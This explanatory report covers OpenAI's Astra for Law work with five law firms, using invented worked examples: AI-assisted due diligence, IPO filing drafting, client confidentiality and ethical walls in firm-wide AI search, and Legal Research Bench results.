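The following deal is invented. A private equity fund is buying all the shares of a company that repairs hospital scanners. The company makes a profit of $25 million a year, and the fund has agreed to pay 12 times that, or $300 million. The data room contains 240 customer contracts. Six of them need attention, and the report's entry on customer consents might look like this:

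| Customer | Revenue a year | Finding | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield Hospitals | $6 million | Customer can end the contract on 30 days' notice if the company changes owner without its consent | Amendment 2 (2023), section 4 | Get consent before closing |
| Carrow Clinics | $2.1 million | Company needs consent for any "transfer", which includes a sale of its shares | Agreement, sections 1 and 17 | Get consent before closing |
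| Three imaging centres | $900,000 in total | Company must give notice within 10 days of a change of owner | Section 12 of each agreement | Send notices after closing |
| Eastmoor University Hospital | $3.4 million | Unclear, because the schedule of special termination rights is missing | Agreement, section 15 | Ask the seller for the schedule |

A lawyer could check the Carrow finding in a couple of minutes by opening the two sections. Without the reference to section 1, the finding would look wrong, because section 17 refers only to a "transfer", not to shares.

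The report also needs to reflect the structure of the deal. Suppose 150 of the other contracts bar the company from assigning (transferring) them to another business without the customer's consent. When a buyer purchases a company's shares, the company usually remains the party to its contracts, so an ordinary ban on assignment doesn't apply. A system that missed this would wrongly flag all 150 contracts. The fund might then ask 150 customers for consent it didn't need, and some would demand a discount in return. But if the parties later decided to transfer the contracts to a new company instead of selling the shares, all 150 clauses would matter, and the lawyers would need to run the review again.

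The contracts with no reported problem are harder to check. The report should list all 234 of them, along with any files the system couldn't read. If the system had made one mistake among the 234, a lawyer who reread 40 at random would have only a 17 per cent chance of finding it. Rereading the largest customers' contracts would be better, because a mistake there would cost the most.

Northfield's original 2019 agreement has no clause about a change of owner. The 2023 amendment added one, but the seller filed the amendment in a folder called "Pricing updates". A reviewer who read only the main agreement would clear the contract, and the fund would complete the purchase without asking for consent.

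If Northfield then left, the company would lose about $2 million in profit a year. The fund paid 12 times profit, or $24 million, for that income. Northfield might instead stay and use its right to leave to negotiate a lower price. A 10 per cent discount would cost the company $600,000 a year and reduce its value by $7.2 million at the same multiple. The fund might recover some of this from the seller if the seller had promised that no such consents were needed, but it would have to bring a claim, and the purchase agreement might limit the amount. The fund could have protected itself before signing by making Northfield's consent a condition of closing.

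### Hours instead of several days

The system is meant to produce these reports in hours, compared with several days for manual review by teams of lawyers. No published measurement supports this claim. Sugue says the system "is being built to" work this fast, but gives no test, number of documents or comparison with a team of lawyers. Ropes & Gray's AI page also describes workflows for private equity and asset management clients as "compressing days of manual work", without giving numbers.

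The goal is plausible for a first report. If the 240 contracts in the example average 30 pages and a lawyer reads 60 pages an hour, reading them takes 120 hours, or a working week for three lawyers. A model can read many contracts at once, so it can finish much sooner. But the lawyers still have to check the findings, and it is unclear whether the promised hours include that time.

The closest thing to a figure from the firm is about drafting rather than diligence. In Bloomberg Law's *Best Lawyers, Best AI* (2025), Jackie Cohen, a partner who works on mergers, described giving junior lawyers a term sheet for an unusual cryptocurrency deal and an agreement from a different area of law. With AI, they had a first draft in about 20 minutes. Cohen would have expected the research and assembly to take four or five hours. The lawyers then changed the draft "monumentally" before sending it out. This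 is one partner's recollection of one deal, but it suggests that AI might save time in diligence by helping lawyers gather material faster, though they may spend as much time as before judging it.

Speed also doesn't measure how many problems a system misses. Suppose a system catches 95 per cent of the contracts that matter, and its misses are independent. If the data room held six such contracts, the system would catch all six only about 74 per cent of the time. Human teams miss things too, so a fair test would give the same data room to the system and to a team of lawyers, then compare what each missed and how long each took.

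The firm has not disclosed its financial terms with OpenAI or a timetable for using the system. No report of the system's use on a live deal seems to have appeared by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because law firms seldom reveal which software they used on a client's deal. The firm's AI page describes teams testing vendors' products "against real matters", so lawyers may have tried a prototype on real documents.

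Ropes & Gray's summer associates, who are law students, had used AI for contract review and due diligence before the OpenAI project, according to Law360's *For Summer Associate AI, Ropes & Gray Rethinks The Cloud*. That project is more ambitious because it aims to automate the whole process from data room to report.

### Julie Jones's case for faster diligence

In September, Ropes & Gray's chair, Julie Jones, said the collaboration would bring AI to "the most time-intensive legal work", beginning with due diligence. This implies that other kinds of work will follow, though the firm hasn't named them. Jones wanted lawyers to apply their experience earlier in a deal, "at greater speed and depth".

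More thorough review could prove as valuable as faster review. If reading another contract costs very little, the lawyers can review every customer contract instead of only those above $500,000. Even a small contract can contain a serious problem, such as a promise never to sell to a customer's competitors.

Jones had made a commercial argument for AI a year earlier, telling Bloomberg Law that top firms could "recapture a lot of work that we've lost on cost". Ropes & Gray advised on about 185 deals in the first three quarters of 2025, while Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, which have about twice as many lawyers, each advised on more than 500. Ropes & Gray hoped that AI would free its lawyers to take on more deals, including mid-sized ones that usually bring in lower fees. David Blittner, who leads its private equity practice, pointed out that large investors now buy companies of many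 sizes. A firm that turns down an investor's smaller deals may find it harder to keep getting the bigger ones.

Diligence is a sensible place to look for savings because its cost doesn't shrink in line with the price of the company. At an assumed $800 an hour, the 120 hours of reading in the scanner example would cost $96,000, or about 0.03 per cent of a $300 million price. For a $30 million company with the same number of contracts, it would be about 0.3 per cent.

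But a firm that charges by the hour earns less from each deal when the reading takes less time. Jones's plan depends on winning enough extra deals, or on charging fixed fees and keeping part of the saving. Ropes & Gray hasn't published how it would charge for work done with the system.

Clients could also keep the saving for themselves by doing more of the review in-house. Jones expects them to do less, arguing that automated tracking of precedents and standard terms could shrink companies' legal departments, and that those departments can't match what an outside firm learns from working across an industry. That experience helps a firm judge whether a term is normal in the market, but it matters less for finding consent clauses in 240 contracts. Since November, any company with ChatGPT Enterprise has been able to apply for Astra for Law, so clients may well do the first reading themselves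 and pay a firm like Ropes & Gray to assess the results.

Jones thought it was "way too early" to conclude that AI would replace large numbers of junior lawyers. Their training may still suffer, because reading data rooms is one of the main ways that junior deal lawyers learn to recognise a bad contract, and the firm will need people who can do that to check the system. The firm lets lawyers count up to 100 hours a year of AI training and experimentation towards their hours targets, and first-year associates can spend 20 per cent of their creditable time this way. That should make them good at using the tools, but they will still need to read many contracts.

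### Where OpenAI fits among the firm's tools

Ropes & Gray writes on its AI page that "no single vendor owns our roadmap", reasoning that a firm with a single technology partner inherits that partner's limitations, prices and risks. In October 2025 the firm was testing "hundreds" of tools, according to Jones. Jones described its lawyers as "systems integrators" who choose, adapt and combine products for big clients.

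Hebbia's product overlaps most with the OpenAI system. In August 2025, Ropes & Gray expanded its use of Hebbia's Matrix platform, which finds key provisions and extracts data from large sets of documents for deal and fund teams. Hebbia's staff also helped the firm design custom workflows. OpenAI's system could eventually replace Hebbia in diligence, and the firm would then use Hebbia only to compare fund agreements, a task for which one partner has found it particularly useful. The firm could also run both systems on the same data room and have lawyers examine every contract on which the systems disagree. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that both systems make.

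The other tools mostly do different jobs. Ropes & Gray (2025) announced that Centari turns the firm's records of past deals into structured data, so lawyers can see which terms are common in the market. Draftwise lets lawyers consult the firm's past work in Microsoft Word as they write (Draftwise, 2025). A lawyer might learn from the diligence system that a customer can end its contract after the company is sold, and could then use Centari to see how buyers in similar deals handled that risk and Draftwise to find wording for the purchase agreement. No public evidence shows that the three tools are connected, so a lawyer may have to move information from one to the next.

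Intapp's software is less closely related to contract review. Its DealCloud product tracks client relationships and business opportunities, and its Celeste product lets lawyers ask questions about that information in plain language. Intapp also plans to build custom AI agents with Ropes & Gray, so OpenAI is not the firm's only partner for that kind of work (Intapp, 2026).

OpenAI's role so far is fairly narrow, since it is helping to build one system for one demanding task. Ropes & Gray also represented Advent and Bain when they invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

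A custom system is harder to replace than a subscription, which makes the firm's policy somewhat harder to follow. If another company's model became better at reading contracts, Ropes & Gray could move its checklists and test cases to that model. But the firm would probably have to rebuild the parts that depend on ChatGPT Enterprise, and its lawyers would need to test the new system before using it on a client's deal.

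## How does Cooley's GO Public tool work?

OpenAI describes GO Public as a tool for preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI says the tool drafts the registration statement, identifies risks that need management's attention, and applies changes in the deal throughout the document so that lawyers can review the consequences together. Cooley doesn't appear to have described the tool publicly.

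### Why the Form S-1 is hard to keep consistent

A company's lawyers start work months before its shares begin trading. They check that the company issued its existing shares and stock options properly, read its main contracts, and help it assemble a board that meets the stock exchange's rules. They also work on the Form S-1, which Cooley (2025) called one of the most important and time-consuming parts of the process. Anthropic's filing has 90 pages on risk alone (Hutchinson, 2026).

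Several groups write the document. Lawyers usually draft the description of the business with the company's executives, the finance team explains the results, and the auditors check the accounts. The underwriters, the banks that will sell the shares, have their own lawyers, who ask for evidence behind each claim. The same fact, such as the largest customer's share of revenue, may appear in the summary, the risk factors, the description of the business and the notes to the accounts. If each group updates only its own part, the sections will conflict.

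The facts also keep changing. A company usually sends its first draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidentially, gets comments about four weeks later and answers them with a new draft, often several times. If a quarter ends in the meantime, the company may have to add new results. Early drafts leave the price and the number of shares blank. The company fills in an estimated price range shortly before its executives meet investors, and usually settles the final price with the underwriters the evening before trading starts. The lawyers then have very little time to correct every number that depends on the price.

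Mistakes can be expensive because investors can generally sue the company over an important one, even if it was innocent. Small errors can also cause delay. In *Three Avoidable IPO Filing Mistakes That Can Derail a Public Offering*, Muthukrishnan (2026) urges finance staff to deal with "seemingly routine issues" before filing.

### Drafting the filing and finding risks

Drafting is probably the easier job for a model, because every completed S-1 is public and there are thousands to learn from. Cooley worked on more than 1,000 public offerings between 2016 and 2024, for companies or banks, according to its *Capital Markets* page. Its competitors can read the finished filings too, but they can't see the abandoned drafts or know why a partner chose one description of a business over another. Cooley's main contribution to the tool may therefore be its lawyers' judgement about which examples to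 follow.

OpenAI's phrase about risks could refer to risks that the filing should disclose or to problems that management should fix before the listing. Some risks are both. Suppose a customer that provides 30 per cent of revenue can leave three months after the shares start trading. Investors need to know this, but management may want to negotiate an extension before investors read about it. Lawyers can find the termination date in the contract, but they have to ask management whether the customer is likely to stay.

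Many filings warn that the company "could" suffer a data breach, but copying that wording may mislead investors if the company has already had one. American courts have allowed lawsuits over warnings that presented a past event as only a possibility. A tool would need the company's incident reports or board minutes, as well as the draft, to catch this problem. It is unclear whether GO Public has access to such documents.

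A model can write another dozen risk factors in seconds, but a longer list isn't necessarily better, because the serious risks become harder to find. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, a company whose risk section runs past 15 pages must add a short summary, which is another place where a fact can go out of date. Anthropic's filing exceeds the 15-page threshold six times over.

### Adding 2 million shares

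Companies often enlarge an offering when investors want more shares than expected. In August 2026, for example, the biotechnology company Braveheart Bio raised $383 million in an enlarged IPO, according to Law360's *Goodwin, Covington Lead Braveheart Bio's $383M IPO*. Cooley's tool had no known part in that deal.

In an invented example, a software company has 40 million shares, $60 million in cash, a $30 million loan and $68 million of equity (its assets minus its debts). It plans to sell 10 million new shares at $20 each. The underwriters keep 7 per cent of the money they raise, and other costs come to $4 million. Demand is strong, so the company decides to sell 12 million shares instead. Gross proceeds, the money raised before costs, rise from $200 million to $240 million.

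| Section of the S-1 | Figure | 10 million shares | 12 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering summary | Shares in existence after the sale | 50 million | 52 million |
| Offering summary | Extra shares the underwriters may buy (15 per cent) | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Use of proceeds | Net proceeds, after costs | $182 million | $219.2 million |
| Use of proceeds | Effect of a $1 change in the share price | $9.3 million | $11.2 million |
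| Capitalization | Cash after the sale | $242 million | $279.2 million |
| Capitalization | Equity after the sale | $250 million | $287.2 million |
| Dilution | Net tangible assets per share after the sale | $5.00 | $5.52 |
| Dilution | Dilution per share for new investors | $15.00 | $14.48 |

The offering summary sets out the basic terms near the front of the document, so its figures are easy to update. The use of proceeds section explains how the company will spend the money. Somebody has to decide whether the extra $37.2 million the company will receive should go to research, acquisitions or the bank account, because no formula can determine that.

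The capitalization section shows the company's cash, debt and equity before and after the sale. The figures for after the sale are based on the company keeping the new money as cash. If management instead used $30 million of it to repay the loan, cash would be $249.2 million and debt would be zero, but equity would stay at $287.2 million. The lawyers would also need to remove or rewrite any warning about the loan's restrictions.

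Dilution is the difference between the price of a share and the net tangible assets behind it. This company has no intangible assets such as goodwill, so its net tangible assets per share are its equity divided by the number of shares. In the original deal, an investor pays $20 for a share with $5.00 of assets behind it, so the dilution is $15.00. Selling more shares reduces the dilution to $14.48, because each extra share brings in much more than $5.00.

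This result is confusing because "dilution" also commonly means the shrinking of existing owners' stakes. In that sense, the larger offering increases dilution, since the original owners keep 76.9 per cent of the company instead of 80 per cent. A model could calculate both figures correctly and still wrongly write that the larger offering "increases dilution to new investors".

SEC rules let a company register up to 20 per cent more in value with a short extra filing, and an increase from $200 million to $240 million is exactly 20 per cent. If the company had registered only what it first planned to sell, an offering of 12.5 million shares would probably require a fuller amendment, which could delay the sale.

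### Changes that a word search would miss

A lawyer could search the draft for "10,000,000" and "$200 million" and replace both. That would correct the size of the offering but leave other figures out of date, such as the 50 million shares in the offering summary and the $9.3 million in the use of proceeds section. If the company also has 10,000,000 registered users, a careless replacement would wrongly change that number to 12,000,000.

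A larger offering can also affect sentences that contain no numbers. Suppose the company's founder owns 25.9 million shares, each with one vote. The founder would hold 51.8 per cent of the votes after the original offering but 49.8 per cent after the larger one, so a sentence saying that the founder holds a majority would no longer be true.

The draft probably states that the founder will control the company and can choose its board. It may also call the company a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from some stock exchange rules on independent directors. Both statements become wrong when the offering grows, and they could appear in the summary, the risk factors and the section on management. The company might also need to find new directors. Lawyers would most want to see this kind of consequence alongside the new share count.

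The tool also needs information on who is selling. If existing shareholders sold the extra 2 million shares, investors would still pay $240 million, but the company would receive nothing from the extra sale. There would be 50 million shares afterwards, not 52 million, and the founder would keep a majority unless the founder was one of the sellers. The net proceeds and dilution figures would not change. An instruction to "increase the offering to 12 million shares" is therefore incomplete, and a good tool would prompt the user for the missing detail.

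### How the tool could carry a change through

OpenAI hasn't published the mechanism. A sensible design would store each deal term once and calculate the dependent figures with ordinary code, which is more reliable at arithmetic than a language model. The model could then check the whole document for statements that the new figures make false, such as the one about the founder's control.

Companies already use filing software, including Workiva's, to link one number to every place it appears, so the first half of that design would not be new. GO Public would add the most if it could also find the sentences that nobody had linked.

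Reviewing the consequences in one list should help because different people are responsible for the changes. The finance team can confirm the cash figure, the underwriters can check the share count, and management can decide how to spend the extra money. If the list also showed the reason for each change, a lawyer could quickly see that the founder lost control because of the 52 million figure.

But automatic updating can make mistakes harder to notice. When people update each section by hand, a mistake often produces two figures that disagree, and somebody notices. If a lawyer accidentally typed 12.2 million into GO Public, the wrong number might appear in every section. Comparing sections of the S-1 would not catch the error, so the lawyers would need to check the deal terms against the underwriters' own records.

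Cooley could test this function with public documents. Companies file successive versions of their S-1s, and many show how lawyers revised the text when an offering grew or shrank. The firm could give the tool an old version and the new terms, then compare its changes with those in the next filing. The lawyers' version wouldn't always be right, but each difference would be worth examining.

### IPO GO is a separate product

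Cooley launched IPO GO in February 2025, 19 months before OpenAI announced Astra for Law. It is a free website for executives, lawyers and finance staff at companies planning to go public. Its main feature is a searchable guide to the Form S-1, with drafting notes and commentary labeled "Cooley color". The site also has articles and videos, and the firm planned to update the drafting guide every year.

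Cooley's *IPOs Made Simple* describes the guide as interactive and contrasts it with other IPO tools that "tend to be static". Here, "interactive" means that users can search the guide and open notes on particular topics. On the IPO GO site, Cooley offers to "walk you through" the S-1, but the company and its lawyers still have to write it. GO Public would draft it for a particular company and keep revising the draft as the deal changed.

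There is no public evidence that Cooley used the guide as a source of instructions for GO Public, though it would be an obvious one because it already sets out the firm's advice section by section. There is also no sign that companies can use GO Public themselves, although they can use IPO GO.

### What Cooley has made public

Cooley does not seem to have published a statement about GO Public by early December 2026. At the end of November, its capital markets page did not mention the tool, although the page describes the firm's record at length, including its work on the Uber, Zoom and Snowflake IPOs. The page also cites a ranking by the data company Deal Point Data that puts Cooley first for advising companies on US IPOs since 2016.

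This silence is slightly surprising, since Cooley announced both IPO GO and GO Lab. The simplest explanation is that GO Public is still in testing. Cooley may also be keeping quiet for its clients, because a company about to sell shares might not want to advertise that AI drafted the document investors are relying on.

No partner has publicly taken credit for GO Public. No known evidence connects it with Dave Peinsipp, who would be a natural person to lead it as co-creator of IPO GO and co-chair of Cooley's capital markets group. Cooley is not known to have used the tool on any offering. OpenAI's own IPO is an obvious candidate. Cooley is helping to prepare it, according to Pau and Muppidi in *OpenAI Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep*, but neither company has said that the tool will be used.

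## How is client information protected, and what are Latham and Wachtell working on?

OpenAI limits how long it stores a law firm's data and who can read it, and restricts its use in training models. These limits reduce the risk of client information leaking to OpenAI or its other customers. Latham & Watkins is working with OpenAI on the separate problem of leaks between teams inside the same firm. Wachtell Lipton's project is about legal judgement, and very little about it is public.

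### Lawyers' duties to clients

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt into their own. Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep client information confidential and to make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure. Rules 1.7 to 1.9 restrict work that conflicts with the interests of current or former clients. Rule 1.10 extends most of these conflicts from one lawyer to the whole firm.

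An ethical wall can sometimes lift that last restriction, for example when a lawyer who once worked for the other side joins from another firm. When two current clients have opposing interests, a wall alone is not enough, and the firm generally needs informed consent from both. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) warns that if a wall fails, a court can disqualify the entire firm from the case. Pereyra is president of Harvey, which sells software for enforcing such walls.

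The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, but it is the main national guidance. Its strictest advice on confidentiality concerns "self-learning" tools, which use what people type into them to improve later answers. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the particular risks. Lawyers must therefore find out whether a tool is self-learning, as *What Are the Data Privacy Implications of Using AI Tools* (Elliot, 2025) also emphasises. The ABA also warned that a self-learning tool could reveal one client's secrets to lawyers in the same firm who are barred from seeing them.

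The opinion also limits fees. Lawyers who charge by the hour can bill only for time they spend. In the invented scanner deal, a team that spent 10 hours checking an AI-written report couldn't bill for the 120 hours of reading that the report replaced. Fixed fees must be reasonable, so a firm may not be able to charge its old price for a job that AI now does in minutes. Firms also generally can't charge clients for time lawyers spend learning to use AI.

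In a later, more technical AI guide, the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, explains that model providers typically keep data for 30 days unless they approve a customer for zero data retention. A firm that uses a provider's own platform has to negotiate zero retention itself. If the firm uses another company's application, that company controls the setting, so a firm that uses OpenAI's models through Harvey should ask Harvey what OpenAI keeps.

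### What OpenAI stores and who can read it

Riley reports that eligible firms can get zero data retention on the API, and that their ChatGPT Enterprise use is excluded from human review by default. Zero data retention is the stronger protection, but the firms seem to work mostly in ChatGPT, where it may not apply.

OpenAI's standard terms show how much the difference matters:

| Service | How long OpenAI normally keeps prompts and answers |
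|---|---|
| API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse; longer for some features |
| API, zero data retention | Not after it has processed the request, with some exceptions |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, default | Until the user deletes the conversation |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, shortest setting | 90 days |

The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), last updated in May 2026. According to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory, deleted conversations can take up to 30 more days to disappear. A memo about a secret merger could therefore stay on OpenAI's systems for about four months even under the shortest retention setting. Firms in the Trusted Access Program may have negotiated a shorter period, but no such terms are public.

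Exclusion from human review means that OpenAI's staff don't routinely read a firm's conversations, but OpenAI may still keep them and scan them with automated systems. The exclusion applies "by default", so there can be exceptions, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of them for law firms. Its general enterprise terms have allowed authorised employees to open conversations for a few purposes, such as resolving an incident or complying with the law. A firm would want its contract to state who can make an exception and whether OpenAI must tell the firm first.

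Stored data can also become evidence. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, and the obligation ended that September. A future order could be broader, though OpenAI would still be unable to hand over text it hadn't stored.

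Even with zero data retention, files that a customer uploads to OpenAI's storage, and the searchable collections it makes from them, stay there until somebody deletes them, according to OpenAI's API documentation. A firm that uses a tool to search its precedents could therefore turn on zero data retention and still leave thousands of agreements on OpenAI's servers. Encrypted traces of a prompt can also remain for up to 24 hours on the machines that processed it. If the model sends text to an outside service, that service's retention policy applies.

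OpenAI can also, with written notice, make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. In some cases it would then keep the content in encrypted logs, which its staff couldn't read unless the law required it. In others, where OpenAI considers the step reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff could read content that its systems had flagged.

A newer system should make this less necessary. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems check a series of requests for signs of misuse. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Law firms may set off false alarms, since a lawyer defending a hacking suspect has good reason to ask about hacking. A firm could appeal by showing OpenAI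 the conversation, but it might need the client's permission.

### Training on firms' data

OpenAI does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise or API data unless the customer opts in, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. No public terms suggest that Astra for Law is different. This largely answers the ABA's concern about self-learning tools, at least for OpenAI's models.

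But a firm can create a similar risk without training a model. If it adds every signed agreement to the collection that its AI tool searches, the tool can use one client's confidential price in an answer for another client. Sullivan & Cromwell's use of selected precedents is safer than searching everything, provided that whoever selects them checks for confidentiality as well as quality.

### How a firm-wide search can breach an ethical wall

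In an invented example, two clients of the same law firm, Marlow Foods and Pinnacle Capital, are bidding against each other for a snack company that makes $40 million a year in profit. Both have agreed to let the firm act for them if it keeps the two teams separated by an ethical wall. The Pinnacle team has saved a memo recording that Pinnacle's board will pay up to $410 million, or 10.25 times profit.

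A lawyer on the Marlow team asks the firm's AI tool what multiple of profit buyers have been willing to pay for snack companies. It's a proper question. The tool searches the whole firm's files and finds three old deals at between 8 and 9 times profit, but it also finds the memo. It answers, "Between 8 and 10.25 times." The lawyer had planned to recommend bidding $360 million, or 9 times profit, but now recommends $415 million, and Marlow wins the auction.

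The answer never mentioned Pinnacle, and nobody on the Marlow team opened the memo. If the lawyer had clicked on the source, the document system might well have refused access, but the number was already on the screen. Pinnacle has lost the company because of its own law firm, and the two teams may never find out.

Pereyra recommends enforcing walls at three points, which would work like this:

| Point | The check | What it would prevent |
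|---|---|---|
| Search | Is this lawyer allowed to see this document? | The model reading the memo |
| Context | Do these notes and earlier conversations belong to this matter? | An assistant that had helped the Pinnacle team reusing the bid limit for Marlow |
| Output | May everyone who will receive this answer see its sources? | Someone on the Pinnacle team saving an answer in a folder that Marlow's lawyers can open |

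The search check matters most, and it has to run before any text reaches the model. Telling the model not to reveal other clients' information is much weaker protection, because the model would have to recognise that "10.25 times" was secret. A check on the finished answer could miss the figure for the same reason, unless the tool kept a reliable record of every source it used.

The search must also use the lawyer's permissions. AI tools often connect to a document system through their own account, and if that account can open everything, so can anyone who uses the tool. Permissions can also be out of date. If the firm puts up a wall at noon but the search index copies permissions only at midnight, people the wall should block can still find the files for 12 hours.

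Pereyra argues that a tool should skip a document and flag the uncertainty when it can't determine whether the document is off limits. That seems right for confidential material, but the skipped file might be the one amendment that changes a contract, so the lawyer needs to know that something is missing. The warning has to be vague, since "one Pinnacle bid memo withheld" would reveal that Pinnacle was bidding.

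Pereyra also wants each AI agent to work within a single client matter. This would protect clients even when one lawyer has access to several matters, but applied strictly, it would make precedent search impossible, because a precedent nearly always comes from another client's deal. A sensible compromise is to give the agent access to the current matter and a separate library of agreements that the firm has cleared for reuse.

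### Latham's work on permissions and client instructions

Riley describes Latham's work as "governance design", which suggests rules and requirements more than a tool for lawyers to use. The work covers permissions, ethical walls, client instructions and the firm's oversight of how its lawyers use AI. Neither company has published the design.

ChatGPT Enterprise already has some of the necessary controls. Administrators can put users into groups and decide which groups may use particular apps, shared projects or web search. But a law firm's ethical walls are set by client and matter, so two finance lawyers in the same office might need identical tools and completely different documents. Most large firms already record their walls in specialised software such as Intapp's, so the simplest design would have ChatGPT apply those records. Keeping a second list inside ChatGPT would be riskier, because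 the two would eventually differ.

Client instructions are harder to enforce because they differ so much. One bank might forbid any use of AI on its files, while another allows it only if the data stays in Europe. A third client might let lawyers use AI on its current deal but not reuse the signed agreement as a precedent. These terms are often in long documents that a busy associate may not have read. Latham and OpenAI could turn them into settings for each matter, so that the tool blocks forbidden uses. Somebody would still have to interpret vague terms, such as a ban on "public AI tools", which may or may not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

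Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, has handled the same problem more cautiously. OpenAI (2026) reports that the firm introduced ChatGPT Enterprise to its operations teams first, with guidance on what staff could enter, and became more confident about expanding access once its data was stored in Australia. The firm's lawyers who use ChatGPT do so mostly for operational tasks, and the firm supports legal work through approved platforms such as Harvey. This approach avoids many of the difficult questions about walls, but the firm also gives up much of what Astra for Law is meant to do.

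If an opponent challenges a wall, the firm may have to prove which documents its AI tools opened and for whom. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Enterprise customers logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use. These would help, but the firm would also need a record of every document the tool retrieved. That record matters more under zero data retention, because OpenAI would have no copy. The firm would have to keep the logs itself, behind the same walls as the documents, because a list of searches can also reveal a secret deal.

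Latham was a natural choice for this work because it is a very large firm with many potential conflicts and had a senior AI governance role 20 months before Astra for Law launched. Latham & Watkins' *Associate Director & Senior Counsel of AI Governance* (2025), a job description unrelated to OpenAI, makes the holder responsible for the firm's AI rules and their compliance with legal and ethical standards.

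Latham does not appear to have commented publicly on the project. The firm also defends OpenAI in copyright cases, according to Chambers, and is working with OpenAI's customers. In October it teamed up with Harvey to develop tools for setting up investment funds, according to Lewallen's *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (2026). If the permission rules that Latham designs with OpenAI work only inside ChatGPT, the firm will need to enforce the same restrictions separately in Harvey.

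### Wachtell's work on legal judgement

Apart from the mention of Wachtell in Reuters, the only known detail of the firm's project is that it concerns legal work that calls for sophisticated judgement. OpenAI hasn't named a Wachtell tool, and the firm does not seem to have commented on the project. Wachtell is a longtime adviser to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026).

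The subject suits Wachtell, which is known for takeover defence. Its co-founder Martin Lipton invented the "poison pill", which makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive. Faster document review would probably help Wachtell less than it would help Ropes & Gray.

An invented case shows what judgement might mean here. A company's shares trade at $40, and a hostile bidder offers $50. Management believes its plan will lift the shares to $60 in three years. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, $60 is worth about $45 today, so the offer looks better than the plan. A model can do this sum and explain that Delaware courts generally let directors resist a bid if they reasonably see a threat and respond in proportion. But the directors also want to know whether the bidder would go to $55 if they refused, whether the big shareholders would revolt, and how far to trust management's forecast.

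A custom tool such as Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer has a definite task, and a lawyer can check its redlines against the playbook. No playbook covers the takeover question, and two excellent partners might answer it differently. So Wachtell may be helping OpenAI work out what good advice looks like, perhaps by writing hard problems and criticising the model's answers. This is a guess, but it would explain why nobody has announced a tool.

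Such a project would raise its own confidentiality problems. Wachtell's best examples of judgement are in private advice to boards, which it couldn't simply give to OpenAI. Old takeover fights with extensive court records would be safer to use, but their outcomes may already be in the model's training data. Invented cases would avoid both problems, though the partners would have to write them.

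## How well did Astra for Law perform, and have the firms published results?

Astra for Law passed 54 per cent of 200 legal research questions, according to results OpenAI published at launch. GPT-6 Astra, the same model without the legal additions, passed 38.7 per cent using only web search. None of the five firms appears to have published test results for its own tool, and no independent test of Astra for Law seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

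### How the test works

The questions come from Legal Research Bench, a set of 413 questions that the AI testing company Vals AI built with 15 practising lawyers. Each one describes a client's problem and asks for an answer under US law. In a published sample, a Virginia haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers that stopped cooling after four months. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so the company stopped paying the finance business that had bought the trailers and leased them to it. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying. It can't, because a business that accepts equipment under this kind of lease has to keep paying even if the equipment fails.

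For every question, the lawyers also listed what a correct answer must contain, such as a particular statute or exception. The lists have between one and 31 requirements, most commonly ten. An answer passes only if it meets all of them and its cited sources check out. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models failed the trailer question. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine sources but missed one of the 12 requirements, while Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited nothing.

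This strict standard gives good systems lower scores than an ordinary exam would. If a system met each requirement 94 per cent of the time and its misses were independent, it would pass only 54 per cent of questions with ten requirements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned 90.58 per cent of the available marks but passed only 55.29 per cent of the questions, according to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*.

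OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does the marking. Drozdov and colleagues compared its decisions on 341 requirements with the majority view of three lawyers, and it agreed 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for the lawyers themselves. Drozdov and colleagues also report that the judge models they tried didn't favour models from their own company, because each judge agreed with the lawyers least about those models. That is weak evidence, since a judge that marked its own company's models leniently would also disagree with the lawyers about them. Any favouritism should matter little when comparing Astra for Law with GPT-6 Astra, but it could affect a comparison with Claude.

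### What the 54 per cent means

Astra for Law scored 15.3 percentage points higher than the other system's 38.7 per cent, a relative gain of about 40 per cent. The relative improvement is smaller when measured by failures, which fell by a quarter, from 61.3 per cent to 46 per cent. Riley reports that both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort, so a difference in that setting doesn't explain the gap.

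Astra for Law failed 92 of the 200 questions. Some of those answers may have reached the right conclusion but left out a supporting case. Across the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, about 41 per cent of failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, which include the central legal conclusion. If the same share of Astra for Law's failures did so, about 38 of its answers missed such a requirement. The number could be lower, because Astra for Law is a stronger system than most of the 13.

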